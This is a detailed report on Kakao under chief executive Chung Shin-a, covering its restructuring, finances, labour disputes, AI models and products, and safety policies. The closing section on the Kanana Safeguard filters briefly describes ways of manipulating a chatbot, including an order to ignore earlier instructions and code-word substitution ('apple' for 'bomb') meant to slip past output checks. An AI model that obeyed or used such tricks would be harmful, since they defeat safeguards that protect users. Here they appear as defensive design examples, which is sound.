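# Chung Shin-a and Kakao's turn to AI since 2024

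## How Chung Shin-a came to lead Kakao and cut it back

Chung Shin-a is the chief executive of Kakao, the South Korean internet company that runs KakaoTalk, a messenger with nearly 50 million users in the country. She took office in March 2024. At the time, Kakao's founder, Kim Beom-su, was under criminal investigation over the purchase of a music company, and critics accused the group of spreading into too many businesses. By the end of 2025 Chung had cut the number of companies in the group by almost 30 per cent and made KakaoTalk and artificial intelligence (AI) its core. In August 2026 she proposed splitting Kakao in two.

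### Kakao's business and its affiliates

KakaoTalk launched in March 2010 and later captured around 90 per cent of the Korean instant messaging market. Kakao merged with Daum, an older web portal, in 2014, and the group moved into payments, banking, taxi hailing, games, music and online comics.

Messaging on KakaoTalk is free, so Kakao makes its money from advertising, shopping and other services. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.13 trillion won, or about 1.6 billion dollars, according to results published in February (Kakao, 2026). Advertising in KakaoTalk, including messages that businesses pay to send, brought in 373.4 billion won, and shopping in the app, such as gifts that users buy for one another, brought in 253.4 billion. Together these made up less than a third of revenue. The taxi company Kakao Mobility, the payment company Kakao Pay and similar services brought in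 523.9 billion, and music, comics, video and games brought in 910.6 billion.

Most of the rest sits in affiliates, which are separate companies belonging to the group. Kakao tended to grow by adding subsidiaries and leaving their executives largely free to run them. Daum News' *Kakao names first female CEO as part of reform to overcome challenges* described this strategy as loose autonomous management, while critics called it "octopus-style management". By September 2023 Kakao had 142 affiliates.

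Kakao also listed three of its largest affiliates separately: Kakao Games in 2020, then KakaoBank and Kakao Pay in 2021. The listings raised capital for the affiliates, but Kakao's shareholders, who already owned part of each business through their Kakao shares, had reason to object. When an affiliate sells new shares to outsiders, the parent's stake shrinks, and the parent's shareholders receive nothing directly in return. Investors who want only the bank can then buy its shares instead of Kakao's, and the market tends to value a stake held through a parent at less than the same stake held directly. Share sales by insiders made matters worse, and KakaoBank went through what the Korean press called an "eat-and-run" controversy, a phrase for executives selling their shares soon after a listing.

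### The SM Entertainment case

In February 2023 Kakao and Hybe, a large music company, were competing for control of SM Entertainment, a K-pop agency. Hybe made a tender offer, publicly offering to buy SM shares at 120,000 won each. The offer failed because the market price rose above it and shareholders could get more by selling on the exchange. Kakao won control of SM. Prosecutors alleged that Kakao and its associates had placed high-priced orders on four days in February to hold the price above Hybe's offer.

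Kakao went into what it called emergency management in October 2023. Kim took a leading role again as chairman of a new management reform committee, and told employees on 11 December that the company needed fundamental change. He was prepared to change even the company's name, according to Park in *Kakao nominates female CEO*.

The case against Kim then ran for more than two years. Prosecutors indicted Kim, who was in detention, on 8 August 2024, and the Seoul Southern District Court acquitted Kim and the other defendants on 21 October 2025. 최 (2026) reports in *'SM 시세조종' 김범수 무죄 확정…공소청 '상고 포기'* that the judges found too little evidence that anyone at Kakao's internal meetings had agreed to block Hybe by rigging the price, and doubted that Kakao badly needed SM at the time. They also rejected the testimony of the main witness, a former head of investment strategy at Kakao Entertainment, because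 it was inconsistent and had moved towards the prosecution's version under the pressure of a separate investigation and repeated requests for an arrest warrant.

Prosecutors appealed and again asked for 15 years in prison and a fine of 500 million won. The Seoul High Court dismissed the appeal on 20 November 2026. The judges held that Kakao's orders did not have the features of artificial trading, and that a company fighting for control of another may buy the target's shares by normal means even if the price moves. They said that punishing all such buying "could lead to an unlimited expansion of the scope of criminal liability" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring*). A week later prosecutors let the deadline for a further appeal pass, and the acquittal became final (The Korea Times, 2026, *Kakao founder's acquittal finalized as prosecutors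 decide not to appeal*).

The accusation that set off the overhaul therefore ended without a conviction. By then the overhaul was nearly three years old. It was also a response to the sprawl of affiliates and the anger over the listings, both of which predated the accusation.

### Chung's appointment and powers

Kim gave the job to Chung, an investor. She had worked at Boston Consulting Group, eBay's Asia-Pacific headquarters and Naver, Kakao's main domestic rival, before joining the group's venture capital arm, Kakao Ventures, in 2014. She headed it from 2018, backing start-ups in AI, robotics, games and digital health. She joined Kakao's board as a non-executive director in March 2023, and that September took charge of business matters at the CA Council, which coordinates strategy across the group.

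Kakao (2023) announced Chung's nomination as sole chief executive on 13 December. Chung was 48 and would be the first woman to lead the company. Kim told staff the same day that Chung could strengthen Kakao internally and find new growth in AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Beom-su's Bold Move to Replace Leadership*. Before taking office, Chung led a reform task force and met more than a thousand employees in over twenty sessions. Chung became chief executive on 28 March 2024, when Kakao (2024) also promised a single organisation for AI and simpler decision-making.

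Some of the new leadership's first appointments fit poorly with that promise. Chung picked Jeong Kyu-don, a central figure in the KakaoBank "eat-and-run" affair, as chief technology officer. Ryu Geung-seon stayed on as head of Kakao Mobility, although the financial regulator had recommended dismissing Ryu over alleged accounting fraud. Kakao's external oversight body, the Compliance and Trust Committee, recommended that the company deal with the damage such appointments might do to its reputation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Jeongsin-a System Launched... Enhancing Group Cohesion*.

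As chief executive, Chung has authority over Kakao, the parent company, but much of Chung's influence over the rest of the group comes from the Corporate Alignment (CA) Council. Kakao rebuilt the Council in January 2024, with Kim and Chung as co-chairs and the heads of 13 affiliates as participants (Kakao, 2024). Chung's strategy committee became responsible for reviewing each affiliate's performance targets and investments. In February, Kakao published stricter rules for affiliates that wanted to make a new investment, raise money, sell shares or change their governance (Kakao, 2024). Before deciding, they had to go through a risk review by the Council's committees and report to the Compliance and Trust Committee.

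Formally, the Council only gives advice. But it has put its own people on the boards of KakaoBank, Kakao Mobility, Kakao Games, Kakao Entertainment and Kakao Pay, so its advice is hard to ignore.

By January 2026 Chung was chairing the Council without Kim, and Kakao decided that the Council had become unwieldy. According to Kakao's *Reforming the CA Consultative Body Structure* (2026), the company replaced four committees, two divisions and a further unit with three offices, for investment, finance and personnel, and four supervisors for areas such as compliance and public relations. Much of the staff working in those four areas moved to Kakao's headquarters, and Kakao said the aim of the changes was speed.

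Shareholders approved a second term for Chung on 26 March 2026, running to March 2028. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Under Chung Shinah to Lead for 2 More Years*, Chung had by then bought Kakao shares on the open market four times, for about 400 million won in total, and had pledged not to sell them while in office.

### What Kakao sold, merged and spun off

Reports of the restructuring give different starting numbers of affiliates because they count from different dates. The table combines figures from Chung's October 2025 letter to shareholders, as summarised in Financial News' *Kakao Corporation Reduces Affiliates and Introduces ChatGPT* (2025), with later figures from DigitalToday.

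| Date | Affiliates | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (Chung takes charge of business at the CA Council) | 142 | Financial News |
| March 2024 (Chung becomes chief executive) | 132 | Financial News |
| October 2025 | 99 | Financial News |
| End of 2025 | 94 | DigitalToday |
| After the handover of Kakao Games (forecast) | 88 | DigitalToday |

Quartr's *Kakao (035720) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) reports a fall from 150 affiliates to 94 but gives no starting date, and a report in DigitalToday places the whole fall in 2025. That timing is hard to reconcile with the count of 132 in March 2024, so the 150 probably refers to an earlier peak. In the October letter, Chung aimed for around 80 affiliates by the end of 2025, and missed that target by 14. The number of affiliates is a crude measure, since a dormant subsidiary and a bank each count as one.

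Kakao began with an internal reorganisation in spring 2024. Headquarters took direct control of the shopping business, which had been semi-independent, and began to gather AI teams from across the company into one organisation.

Daum came next and was the most contentious. In March 2025 Kakao planned to turn the portal into a separate company, and the union suspected that a sale would follow. Chung told reporters that Daum had structural difficulty growing inside Kakao and needed independent management, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Jeongsin*. She added that "at this point, we are not considering the sale of Daum". A year later Daum belonged to a new company, AXZ, and due diligence for its sale to Upstage, a Korean AI company, was under way. Chung had not ruled out a later sale, and the union's suspicion was proving right.

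During 2025 Kakao also sold its healthcare units, including Kakao Healthcare, to the Cha Bio Group. On 25 March 2026, the day before Chung's reappointment, Kakao Games announced that control would pass to LINE Yahoo, the Japanese internet company. According to the Asia Business Daily, an investment vehicle with money from LINE Yahoo would buy some of the existing shares, 240 billion won of new shares and 60 billion won of convertible bonds. Kakao would become the second-largest shareholder when the deal closed, which the parties planned for May. Kakao Games' revenue had fallen by 25.9 per cent in 2025, and it had made an operating loss of 39.6 billion won, according to Game Industry Library.

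In her October letter, Chung wrote of better cost efficiency across the company, but operating expenses rose by 4 per cent in 2024, with labour among the items that grew, according to Quartr's *Kakao (035720) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. In the last quarter of 2025, they were 3 per cent higher than a year earlier, though revenue had begun to grow faster than costs.

### Where the profit came from

Operating profit rose by about 272 billion won, from 460.2 billion in 2024 to 732.0 billion in 2025. Chung attributed the increase to "structural improvements". A rough breakdown of the accounts suggests that most of it came from growth.

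Part of the gain comes from Kakao removing healthcare from its operating results after the sale to Cha Bio. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Posts Record Results with 8 Trillion Won in Revenue* reports that operating profit grew 48 per cent with this adjustment and 59.1 per cent without it. The higher rate compares 732.0 billion won with 460.2 billion won in 2024. The lower rate implies that the 2024 figure would have been about 495 billion won without healthcare. Removing the loss-making business therefore accounts for roughly 35 billion won of the gain, or an eighth.

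Kakao Pay contributed far more. It moved from an operating loss of 57.5 billion won in 2024, reported by Bizhankook, to a profit of 50.4 billion in 2025, reported by DigitalToday. That improvement of 108 billion won equals about 40 per cent of the group's gain. Around 31 billion of it came from not repeating a one-off loss in 2024, when Kakao Pay wrote off money after two online marketplaces, TMON and WeMakePrice, failed to pay what they owed. Much of the rest came from business growth, including in targeted advertising.

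Excluding healthcare and the write-off, profit rose by about 205 billion won. Group revenue grew by about 3 per cent, or roughly 230 billion won, while operating costs outside healthcare barely changed. Revenue from platform services, which include advertising, shopping, taxis and payments, grew by 11 per cent, while content revenue fell by 5 per cent. About half of the 205 billion won gain came in the fourth quarter, when revenue was up 9 per cent.

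The division cannot be exact, because closing an affiliate removes its sales as well as its costs, and a smaller group may be one reason costs stayed flat. But the most significant disposals, Kakao Games and Daum, had not been completed by the end of 2025, so they cannot explain that year's profit, which Kakao Games was still reducing.

Comparisons over time also depend on which version of the earlier results is used, because Kakao has revised them more than once, as the table shows. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates that Kakao reported a year later.

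| Year | Revenue as first reported (trillion won) | Operating profit as first reported (billion won) | Operating profit after revision (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.106 | 501.9 | about 461 |
| 2024 | 7.874 | 491.5 | 460.2; about 495 without healthcare |
| 2025 | 8.099 | 732.0 | – |

Kakao called 2025 its first year with revenue above 8 trillion won. It had said the same of 2023, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Surpasses 8 Trillion Won in Revenue Last Year... Profitability Declines (Comprehensive)* reported at the time. The later claim holds only because Kakao has since revised its 2023 revenue down to about 7.56 trillion won. The 59 per cent rise in operating profit overstates the turnaround because profit in 2024 was unusually low. The 2025 profit was a record, but only about 26 per cent above the 580.5 billion won Kakao had reported for 2022. Operating profit also excludes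 write-downs of past investments, which pushed Kakao to a net loss of 39 billion won in the fourth quarter of 2025.

### The union's objections

Kakao's employee union, Crew Union, was formed in 2018 and has about 5,000 members across the group. It picketed the shareholders' meeting on the day Chung was appointed, arguing that the promised reform had so far meant only replacing a few chief executives. A year later it protested against the separation of Daum and the sale of Kakao VX, a golf business. In June 2025 workers at Kakao Mobility held a two-hour strike, the first in the group, before reaching a deal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Union Halts First-Ever Strike... Resumes Collective Bargaining with Mobility*.

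Kakao's headquarters had its first strike on 10 June 2026, when staff of Kakao and four affiliates (Kakao Pay, Kakao Enterprise, DK Techin and XL Games) stopped work for four hours. KakaoTalk kept running during the strike. The union counted about 1,500 strikers, and police counted about 500 people marching through Pangyo, the technology district south of Seoul where Kakao has offices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Unions at Five Kakao Affiliates, Including Headquarters and KakaoPay*.

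The immediate cause of the walkout was a dispute over bonuses. DigitalToday reported beforehand that the union wanted a bonus pool equal to 13 to 15 per cent of the parent company's 2025 operating profit, plus shares worth 5 million won per employee. Management offered a pool of 10 per cent that included the shares, and a pay rise of 6.8 per cent. Kim reported for Reuters that the union also complained that management had offered "excessive bonuses" only to executives. The dispute was also about the restructuring. The union's main demands included an end to the job insecurity that came with sales, spin-offs and reorganisation, and it wanted executives to answer for their decisions.

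Management replied to the bonus demand in a statement of 29 May, reported by DigitalToday. It argued that Kakao was competing with global AI companies that had far more capital, and that pay had to leave room for investment and shareholder returns. It called the union's plan a burden "realistically difficult to bear". Chung had already addressed jobs at the shareholders' meeting in March, where she said that the reduction of affiliates was in its final stage, and that further steps would centre on work with strategic partners and would not undermine employment. This assurance had limited value for workers at Daum and Kakao Games, whose companies were then passing to such partners.

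Union members stopped work again on 29 June, taking leave and logging out of the company's systems for the day. 유 (2026) reports in *카카오 2차 파업 마무리···참여 인원 놓고 노사 '온도차'(종합)* that the union counted more than 2,100 participants at five companies, while management counted about 800 at headquarters alone. After 18 rounds of talks, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on 29 July and made it final in August, with a pay rise above the 5.3 per cent at Naver, according to Edaily. The deal settled that year's wages, but the dispute over sales and spin-offs continued in the union's campaign against Chung's plan to split the company.

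## How the AI strategy works: models, partners and KakaoTalk

### Chung's case for starting late

Chung explained Kakao's approach to AI on 11 June 2024, at her first official press event as chief executive. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year and a half earlier, and Kakao was still promising a service of its own by the end of the year. "In the AI era, the first mover does not necessarily win," she said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *CEO Jeongsin*. She thought Kakao was best suited to offering easy services based on relationships.

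The argument is that KakaoTalk gives an assistant more context about its user. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a birthday present has to describe the friend first, while KakaoTalk already holds years of conversation with that friend. Chung made the same case in November 2026, when investors asked about competition from large foreign companies. 정 (2026), in *카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대⋯매출 10% 이상 성장 달성 가능"*, reports her saying that rival agents have to start by linking to a user's email, calendar or messenger, which leaves them dependent on other companies' platforms.

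Kakao also had little choice. Roh Byung-seok, who leads its model development, said in a September 2026 interview that the gap in capital had made competing with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini unthinkable (Kim, 2026, *Kakao Bets Big on 155 Billion 'Kanana' Units*). Chung has also played down the contest, saying that Kakao needs a model that understands a user's context more than one with a high test score (Money Today, *50 million Kakaotalk users and "One Person, One AI"*). That is plausible for gifts, reminders and arrangements with friends, but understanding context gives Kakao no obvious edge in homework, translation or programming, where knowing the user's friends is of little help.

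### What Kakao builds and what it gets from partners

A messenger company spends almost nothing to carry one more text message, but every request to an AI model takes computing power, so the cost of running a trained model, called the inference cost, rises with use. AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user such as booking a table, can raise this cost further because a single task can require many calls to a model. One way for Kakao to limit the cost is an on-device model, a small model that runs on the user's phone, using its processor and battery instead of a company server.

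Kakao calls its own models Kanana. In August 2024 Chung said that Kakao would launch services quickly rather than concentrate its investment on its own large language model, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Kanana family has since grown to at least seven sizes. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest, which Kakao had almost finished training in September 2026, has 155 billion. LG and SK Telecom entered much larger models in a government competition, with 750 billion and 688 billion parameters respectively.

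Much of Kakao's engineering aims to reduce the computing power and memory its models need. According to Kakao, one version of Kanana-2 has 32 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, because it runs only the specialised parts that a task needs. In July 2026 the company released small models for phones, with 3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. Long conversations use a lot of a phone's limited memory, so much of these models' calculation covers only recent text, which Kakao says cuts memory use by up to 72.7 per cent.

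Kakao also wrote its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into the pieces a model processes. Roh said Alibaba's Qwen models need 1.6 times as many pieces for the same Korean sentence, which would raise Kakao's costs by about 60 per cent.

Kakao went to OpenAI for a leading model. On 4 February 2025, Chung and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a partnership that let Kakao use ChatGPT in new services (Fortune, *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea's tech giants*, 2025). The main product, ChatGPT for Kakao, followed that autumn. Users can open it from KakaoTalk's chat list without a separate app, and it can use Kakao's maps, music and gift services (Kakao, 2025).

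The partnership gave Kakao a strong model immediately, but Roh warned that an outside company could suddenly raise its prices "by two or even ten times", and said Kakao would use its own models whenever possible. This is a change of emphasis from March 2025, when, according to The Asia Business Daily's *15th Anniversary Kakao, Executive Workshop*, Chung told executives that Kakao would combine Kanana with OpenAI's GPT and other models, a policy she called orchestration.

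In February 2026 Chung also announced a partnership with Google to work on running AI on Android phones and on Google's planned AI glasses. The companies were discussing whether Kakao would use a cloud service built on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but had not announced an agreement. DigitalToday reported that Chung would work with Google on devices and with OpenAI on consumer services.

Chung has ruled out selling computing power to others. She told investors in August 2026 that AI infrastructure requires huge investment up front, that new generations of chips arrive ever faster, and that growing supply makes lasting profits hard to guarantee (Nam, *Kakao to focus on AI-based services, not infrastructure*, 2026). Naver and SK Telecom, by contrast, are investing heavily in AI data centres. Kakao still needs computers for its own services, and has a data centre in Ansan with room for 120,000 servers.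 It plans to use its own machines more fully and rent outside capacity only when demand surges (이데일리, *AI 키우는 카카오, 서버비 줄인다…트래픽 폭주 땐 클라우드 활용*, 2026).

### How the system would handle a request

Kakao describes its aim as the closest AI rather than the biggest, according to 이 (2026), in *"쉬운 일은 폰에서" 카카오 AI, GPU 덜 쓰는 '카나나' 전략*. It first tries to process a task on the user's phone. For example, if two friends agree to meet at Gangnam Station tomorrow, the model on the phone can process the conversation and suggest a place.

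If a request, such as planning a trip to Jeju Island, is too hard for the small model, the phone removes personal information and sends the request to Kakao's servers. A router called AI Conductor, still in development in August 2026, is meant to estimate the difficulty and choose the cheapest model that can do the job, or a specialised agent. If the task involves a payment, the user has to approve it.

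Kakao estimates that phones and routing together could cut the cost of inference on its servers by up to 90 per cent without loss of performance, according to Lee (2026), in *Kakao AI Sets 6 Trillion Won Revenue Target for 2030*. Phones are supposed to handle about half of all requests, and the 90 per cent includes the saving from this.

Even if phones handled half of all requests, the router would have to send most of the rest to smaller server models for Kakao to save 90 per cent. Suppose that 100 requests would cost 1 won each on a large server model, or 100 won in total. Kakao would have to handle all of them for 10 won. If phones take 50 at no cost to Kakao, the other 50 can cost only 0.2 won each on average. The large model could take no more than 10 of those 50 even if the smaller models were free, and only five if they cost 0.1 won per request.

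The real task is probably harder, because phones would handle the easy requests, which tend to be cheap on a server too. If the easy half cost only 30 of the original 100 won, Kakao would have to cut the cost of the remaining requests from 70 won to 10, or a seventh. The router and the cheaper server models would then provide 60 won of the 90 won saving. The possible saving also depends heavily on the starting point, since a company that already sends simple questions to small models has less to gain than one that uses its largest model for everything.

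There is independent evidence that phones and servers can share work in this way. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean science university, built a system in which the phone first tries to do the task itself, then searches knowledge saved from earlier server answers, and calls the server only if neither works. In image classification, the system came close to the accuracy of a large server model and made 55.61 per cent fewer server calls than earlier phone-and-server systems, according to 정 (2026) in *소형과 대형 AI 서버 협업…스마트폰 AI 빨라진다*. But classifying images is a much narrower task than following a conversation, and the result does not show that phones can handle half of Kakao's requests.

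The design also limits the advantage that Chung claims for Kakao. Private conversations stay on the phone, where the models are smallest, and the large models receive requests without the personal details. Kakao did not train its small models on user data, according to Kakao's *Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct*, so the conversations help only when the phone processes them. The advantage therefore depends largely on how well a very small model can follow conversations between friends.

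Kakao's AI services made an operating loss of about 64 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, a larger loss than in the second quarter, according to *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장* (정, 2026).

### The first services

Chung decided in 2024 to release Kakao's first big consumer AI product, Kanana, as an app separate from KakaoTalk, partly because many KakaoTalk users were new to AI and might be misled by false answers. Kanana entered public testing around May 2025 with two AI characters, Nana for individual users and Kana for group chats. That October, Kakao simplified the app and added characters for tarot, study coaching and insurance advice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Updates Kanana App, Simplifies Initial Screen to Three Tabs*.

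Kakao closed the app in October 2026, about 17 months after the test began (Lee, 2026, *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*). Naver had shut down two standalone AI services in April. People already had KakaoTalk on their phones, but they had to install a separate app and remember to open it, so Kakao gave up its greatest strength in distribution.

On 23 September 2025 Kakao began rolling out what it called the biggest update in KakaoTalk's 15 years. The update added chat folders, message editing, AI summaries and a tab for short videos, and turned the list of friends into a feed of their photos and posts. Chung wanted people to explore KakaoTalk as well as send messages. Many users complained that they now had to scroll past pictures of colleagues and distant acquaintances to find a contact, and within a week Kakao promised to bring the old list back.

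The same event introduced Kanana in KakaoTalk, an assistant that runs on the phone and messages users first, for example to remind them of an appointment that came up in a chat. Chung reported good results from a limited test in February 2026. More than 80 per cent of the people invited had downloaded the model and started using it, and about 70 per cent of testers kept using the service. But the testers had applied to take part, so they were probably keener than the average user. In September Kakao was giving free emoticons to people who signed up, according to Financial News' *Kakao Offers 'Chunsik' Emoticons as It Begins Expanding Kanana Users* (2026).

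Chung also said that people who used this assistant or ChatGPT for Kakao spent about four minutes a day longer in KakaoTalk in the two months after they started than in the two months before. The redesign reached users at around the same time, so they may have spent some of the extra minutes on short videos.

### Kanana Space, Kanvas and AI for all

Kakao's next assistant, Kanana Space, opens anywhere in KakaoTalk when the user swipes with two fingers. Users can speak or type to find something in an old conversation, sort unread messages, manage their schedule or change a setting. Chung presented it on 13 October 2026, and in a demonstration it picked out work messages, summarised them and drafted a reply (Lee, 2026, *Kakao unveils Kanana Space as KakaoTalk expands into AI interface*). A closed test began in December. Shopping, bookings and money transfers are due later.

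Kakao has also developed Kanana-o, a model that can process speech and images on a phone, and is expected to use it in Kanana Space, according to *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보…멀티모달 AI 기술 순차 공개* (변, 2026).

Kanvas, announced on the same day, is for personal computers. It lets people set up a team of agents, give each one a job, and schedule recurring tasks. In the first half of 2027, Kakao plans to open a space in KakaoTalk where users can reach their own agents and those made by Kakao or other companies.

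Kakao's AI agents need outside services to complete tasks such as ordering food. In August 2025, Kakao opened PlayMCP, a platform where developers can register tools for AI services to use. A year later, it announced a partnership with Coupang Eats, a food delivery company. Under the plan, KakaoTalk would detect from a conversation that people want food, suggest dishes based on their past preferences, and take the order and payment. Kakao hopes to earn commissions on such purchases, as well as revenue from AI advertising and subscriptions. Edaily notes that Kakao's planned split could complicate the work, because KakaoTalk would need separate contracts to share data with Kakao Pay and Kakao Mobility.

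Kakao is also building a service for the South Korean government's AI-for-all project, which aims to give every citizen access to a Korean-made AI agent. Three groups of companies are taking part and planned to release their first services at the end of 2026, according to *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은* (김, 2026). Kakao's group will use AI models from LG and expertise from an AI chip company. People who struggle with smartphones will be able to phone the service through the telecoms company LG Uplus, according to Money Today's *Jung Shin-ah, Kakao CEO*.

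Chung wants several specialised agents to work for each person on matters such as debt, jobs or care. In mid-October Kakao still planned a full launch by the end of the year and set a target of 5 million monthly users, according to *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표* (변, 2026). Users will open the service through KakaoTalk or on the web.

### Sign-ups and active users

ChatGPT for Kakao had 13 million sign-ups by the end of June 2026, the largest user number for Kakao's AI. That total includes people who tried the service once and never came back. Chung acknowledged in August that activity now mattered more than sign-ups. She said users sent more than six messages a day on average and spent nearly eight minutes in the service, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao*. Those averages do not show how many of the 13 million were still active.

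Chung expects all the AI services in KakaoTalk together to reach 10 million monthly users by the end of 2026. That target is lower than the number of people who have signed up for ChatGPT for Kakao alone, which suggests that many of them were not using it regularly. In November she said the target was within reach, but conceded that the services had spread more slowly that year than investors had hoped.

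| Service | What the number counts | Users (millions) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| KakaoTalk | Monthly users in South Korea | 49.7 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| ChatGPT's own app | Monthly users in South Korea, according to Mobile Index | 18.76 | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Kakao | All sign-ups since launch | About 13 | End of June 2026 |
| All AI services in KakaoTalk | Monthly users (target) | 10 | End of 2026 |
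| Kakao's AI-for-all service | Monthly users (target) | 5 | No date given |

Ten million would be a fifth of KakaoTalk's users and just over half the number who use ChatGPT's own app. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT app figure comes from Mobile Index, an outside data service, while Kakao counts its own users, and many people use both. But the ChatGPT app gained about 5.7 million monthly users in South Korea in the year to October 2026, even though ChatGPT was available inside KakaoTalk for almost all of that time.

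## What Chung and Kakao have said and done about AI safety

### Chung's own statements

Chung's comments on AI safety are mostly about people staying in charge of AI. In a New Year address on 2 January 2026, she promised "human-centric AI" that would understand users' intentions and lead them to their next step (Kakao, 2026). In its account of the speech, Kakao also promised more on-device AI to protect privacy, but did not quote Chung on that point. On 7 January, she told new recruits that AI tools were their "copilot" and that the questions they asked and the judgements they made were what mattered (Kakao, 2026).

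Chung made her most specific statement on user control in a keynote on 13 October 2026. She cited a survey in which fewer than 1 per cent of users made advanced use of AI and about 20 per cent used it for ordinary chat. According to 정, she said that KakaoTalk users can choose what the AI remembers and which agents they use because people want different amounts of help. Users could not yet try these controls because the main services she had in mind, Kanana Space and Kanvas, were still in preparation.

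In February, Chung told investors that more than 60 per cent of the main uses of Kanana in KakaoTalk began with a message from the AI, according to DigitalToday. She presented this as a strength that only Kakao could offer. But Kakao's ethics rules commit it to preventing people from depending too much on AI, and that aim may conflict with having the assistant start conversations.

In these statements, Chung did not discuss any severe or catastrophic risks from AI, such as systems escaping human control or helping people make weapons.

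### Kakao's ethics rules and the Seoul pledge

Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* sets out ten principles for responsible AI, covering human rights, discrimination, security, privacy and user protection, among other things. Most are broad aims. Under the transparency principle, Kakao will explain how its AI works and what the risks are only as far as this does not harm its competitiveness.

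In May 2024 Kakao and 13 other companies signed a pledge at an event alongside the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. The Korea Times (2024) described the pledge as voluntary. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits them to looking for risks in their AI, using the results of internal tests in development, responding to safety incidents, and considering the results of outside tests "where appropriate".

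The same summit also produced a stricter set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Freshfields, a law firm, companies that joined agreed to publish the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The 16 signatories that AI Seoul Summit (2024) listed that September included Naver and Samsung Electronics but not Kakao. In the business pledge, Kakao recognised these commitments and promised to work in line with them, which is weaker than signing them.

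Naver's safety framework covers both loss of control and the use of AI to develop biochemical weapons (NAVER, 2024). Kakao's principles focus more on the everyday risks of a consumer service. That is understandable because Kakao builds mostly small models, but it is also building agents that can act and spend money for people. Financial News reported in October 2026 that Kakao had drawn up ethics principles for AI that acts on people's behalf, and that Ha Jin-hwa, who works on AI communication at the company, had spoken at a conference about agents that break ethical rules.

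### Who reviews a model before release

Kakao announced its AI Safety Initiative on 23 October 2024. The initiative is a set of internal guidelines covering an AI system from design to later updates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. Staff are supposed to identify, assess and then respond to risks. They class a risk as technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a person does.

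Kakao describes three levels of review but clearly identifies only two, a dedicated AI Safety team and a body that manages risk across the company. Developers also work through a seven-item checklist, which includes bias and transparency, at four stages from planning to operation. A Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee checks for risks across the group in advance. Kakao set it up in April 2024 to replace a committee that had reviewed affiliates one by one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency*.

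Kakao does not say in this description who can stop a release, at what level of risk a model must be held back, or what happens if the reviewers and the product team disagree. The reviewers may well be able to stop a release in practice, but outsiders cannot tell.

In August 2026 Kakao published safety scores for its two small Kanana models for phones. It used AssurAI, a Korean safety test it developed with KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association, and had an AI model grade the answers. Both Kakao models scored 0.70. Google's Gemma models of similar size scored 0.68 and 0.66, and Alibaba's Qwen models 0.58 and 0.62, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

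The lead over the smaller Gemma model is slim, and Kakao helped write the test, ran it and chose the models to compare. The test's 35 risk factors are not meant to be complete. *AssurAI* (2025) explains that they were chosen partly because test data for them was easy to build. Kakao published the scores three weeks after releasing the models. It plans to make safety tests routine before future public releases and to extend them to agents, but has not announced a pass mark.

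### How Kanana Safeguard screens a conversation

Kakao's most concrete piece of safety work is Kanana Safeguard, a set of three filter models that it released on 27 May 2025. Anyone may use and modify them, including for commercial purposes, according to Kakao (2025). A filter model does not talk to the user. It reads what the user and the AI write and judges whether the text is safe. A service using all three could work like this:

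1. The user sends a message. Safeguard-Prompt looks for attempts to manipulate the AI, such as an order to ignore its earlier instructions.
2. Safeguard-Siren looks for requests that need legal or professional care, for example a question about disinfecting a cut with soju, a Korean spirit.
3. The main model, Kanana Safeguard, checks the message for seven kinds of harm: hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and misinformation.
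4. If the service lets the message through, its AI writes an answer. Kanana Safeguard then reads the question and answer together before the user sees the reply.

The main filter checks both the user's question and the AI's answer. If someone asks how to steal a friend's belongings, the filter may flag the question as crime. It should classify the exchange as unsafe if the AI gives a method and safe if the AI refuses. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* explains that checking only the answer would leave a gap, because a user can tell the AI to write "apple" wherever it means "bomb".

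Checking both sides costs money because one request can now need three or more model runs. Kakao therefore kept the filters small, at 8 billion parameters for harder judgements and 2.1 billion for simpler ones. Each filter outputs a single token, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the type of risk.

Kakao is fairly open about its filters' limits. A verdict of "safe" means only that the text falls outside the filter's listed categories. At launch, Kakao set Safeguard-Prompt to avoid blocking innocent messages, even though this meant missing more attacks, and relied on the check of the answer to catch them. Siren does not track the conversation, according to the model summary *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*, so it may miss a request spread over several messages.

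### How well the filters did in tests

Developers usually grade such filters by their F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 0.80, or 80 out of 100, could mean that a filter catches 80 of every 100 harmful texts and that 20 of every 100 texts it flags are harmless.

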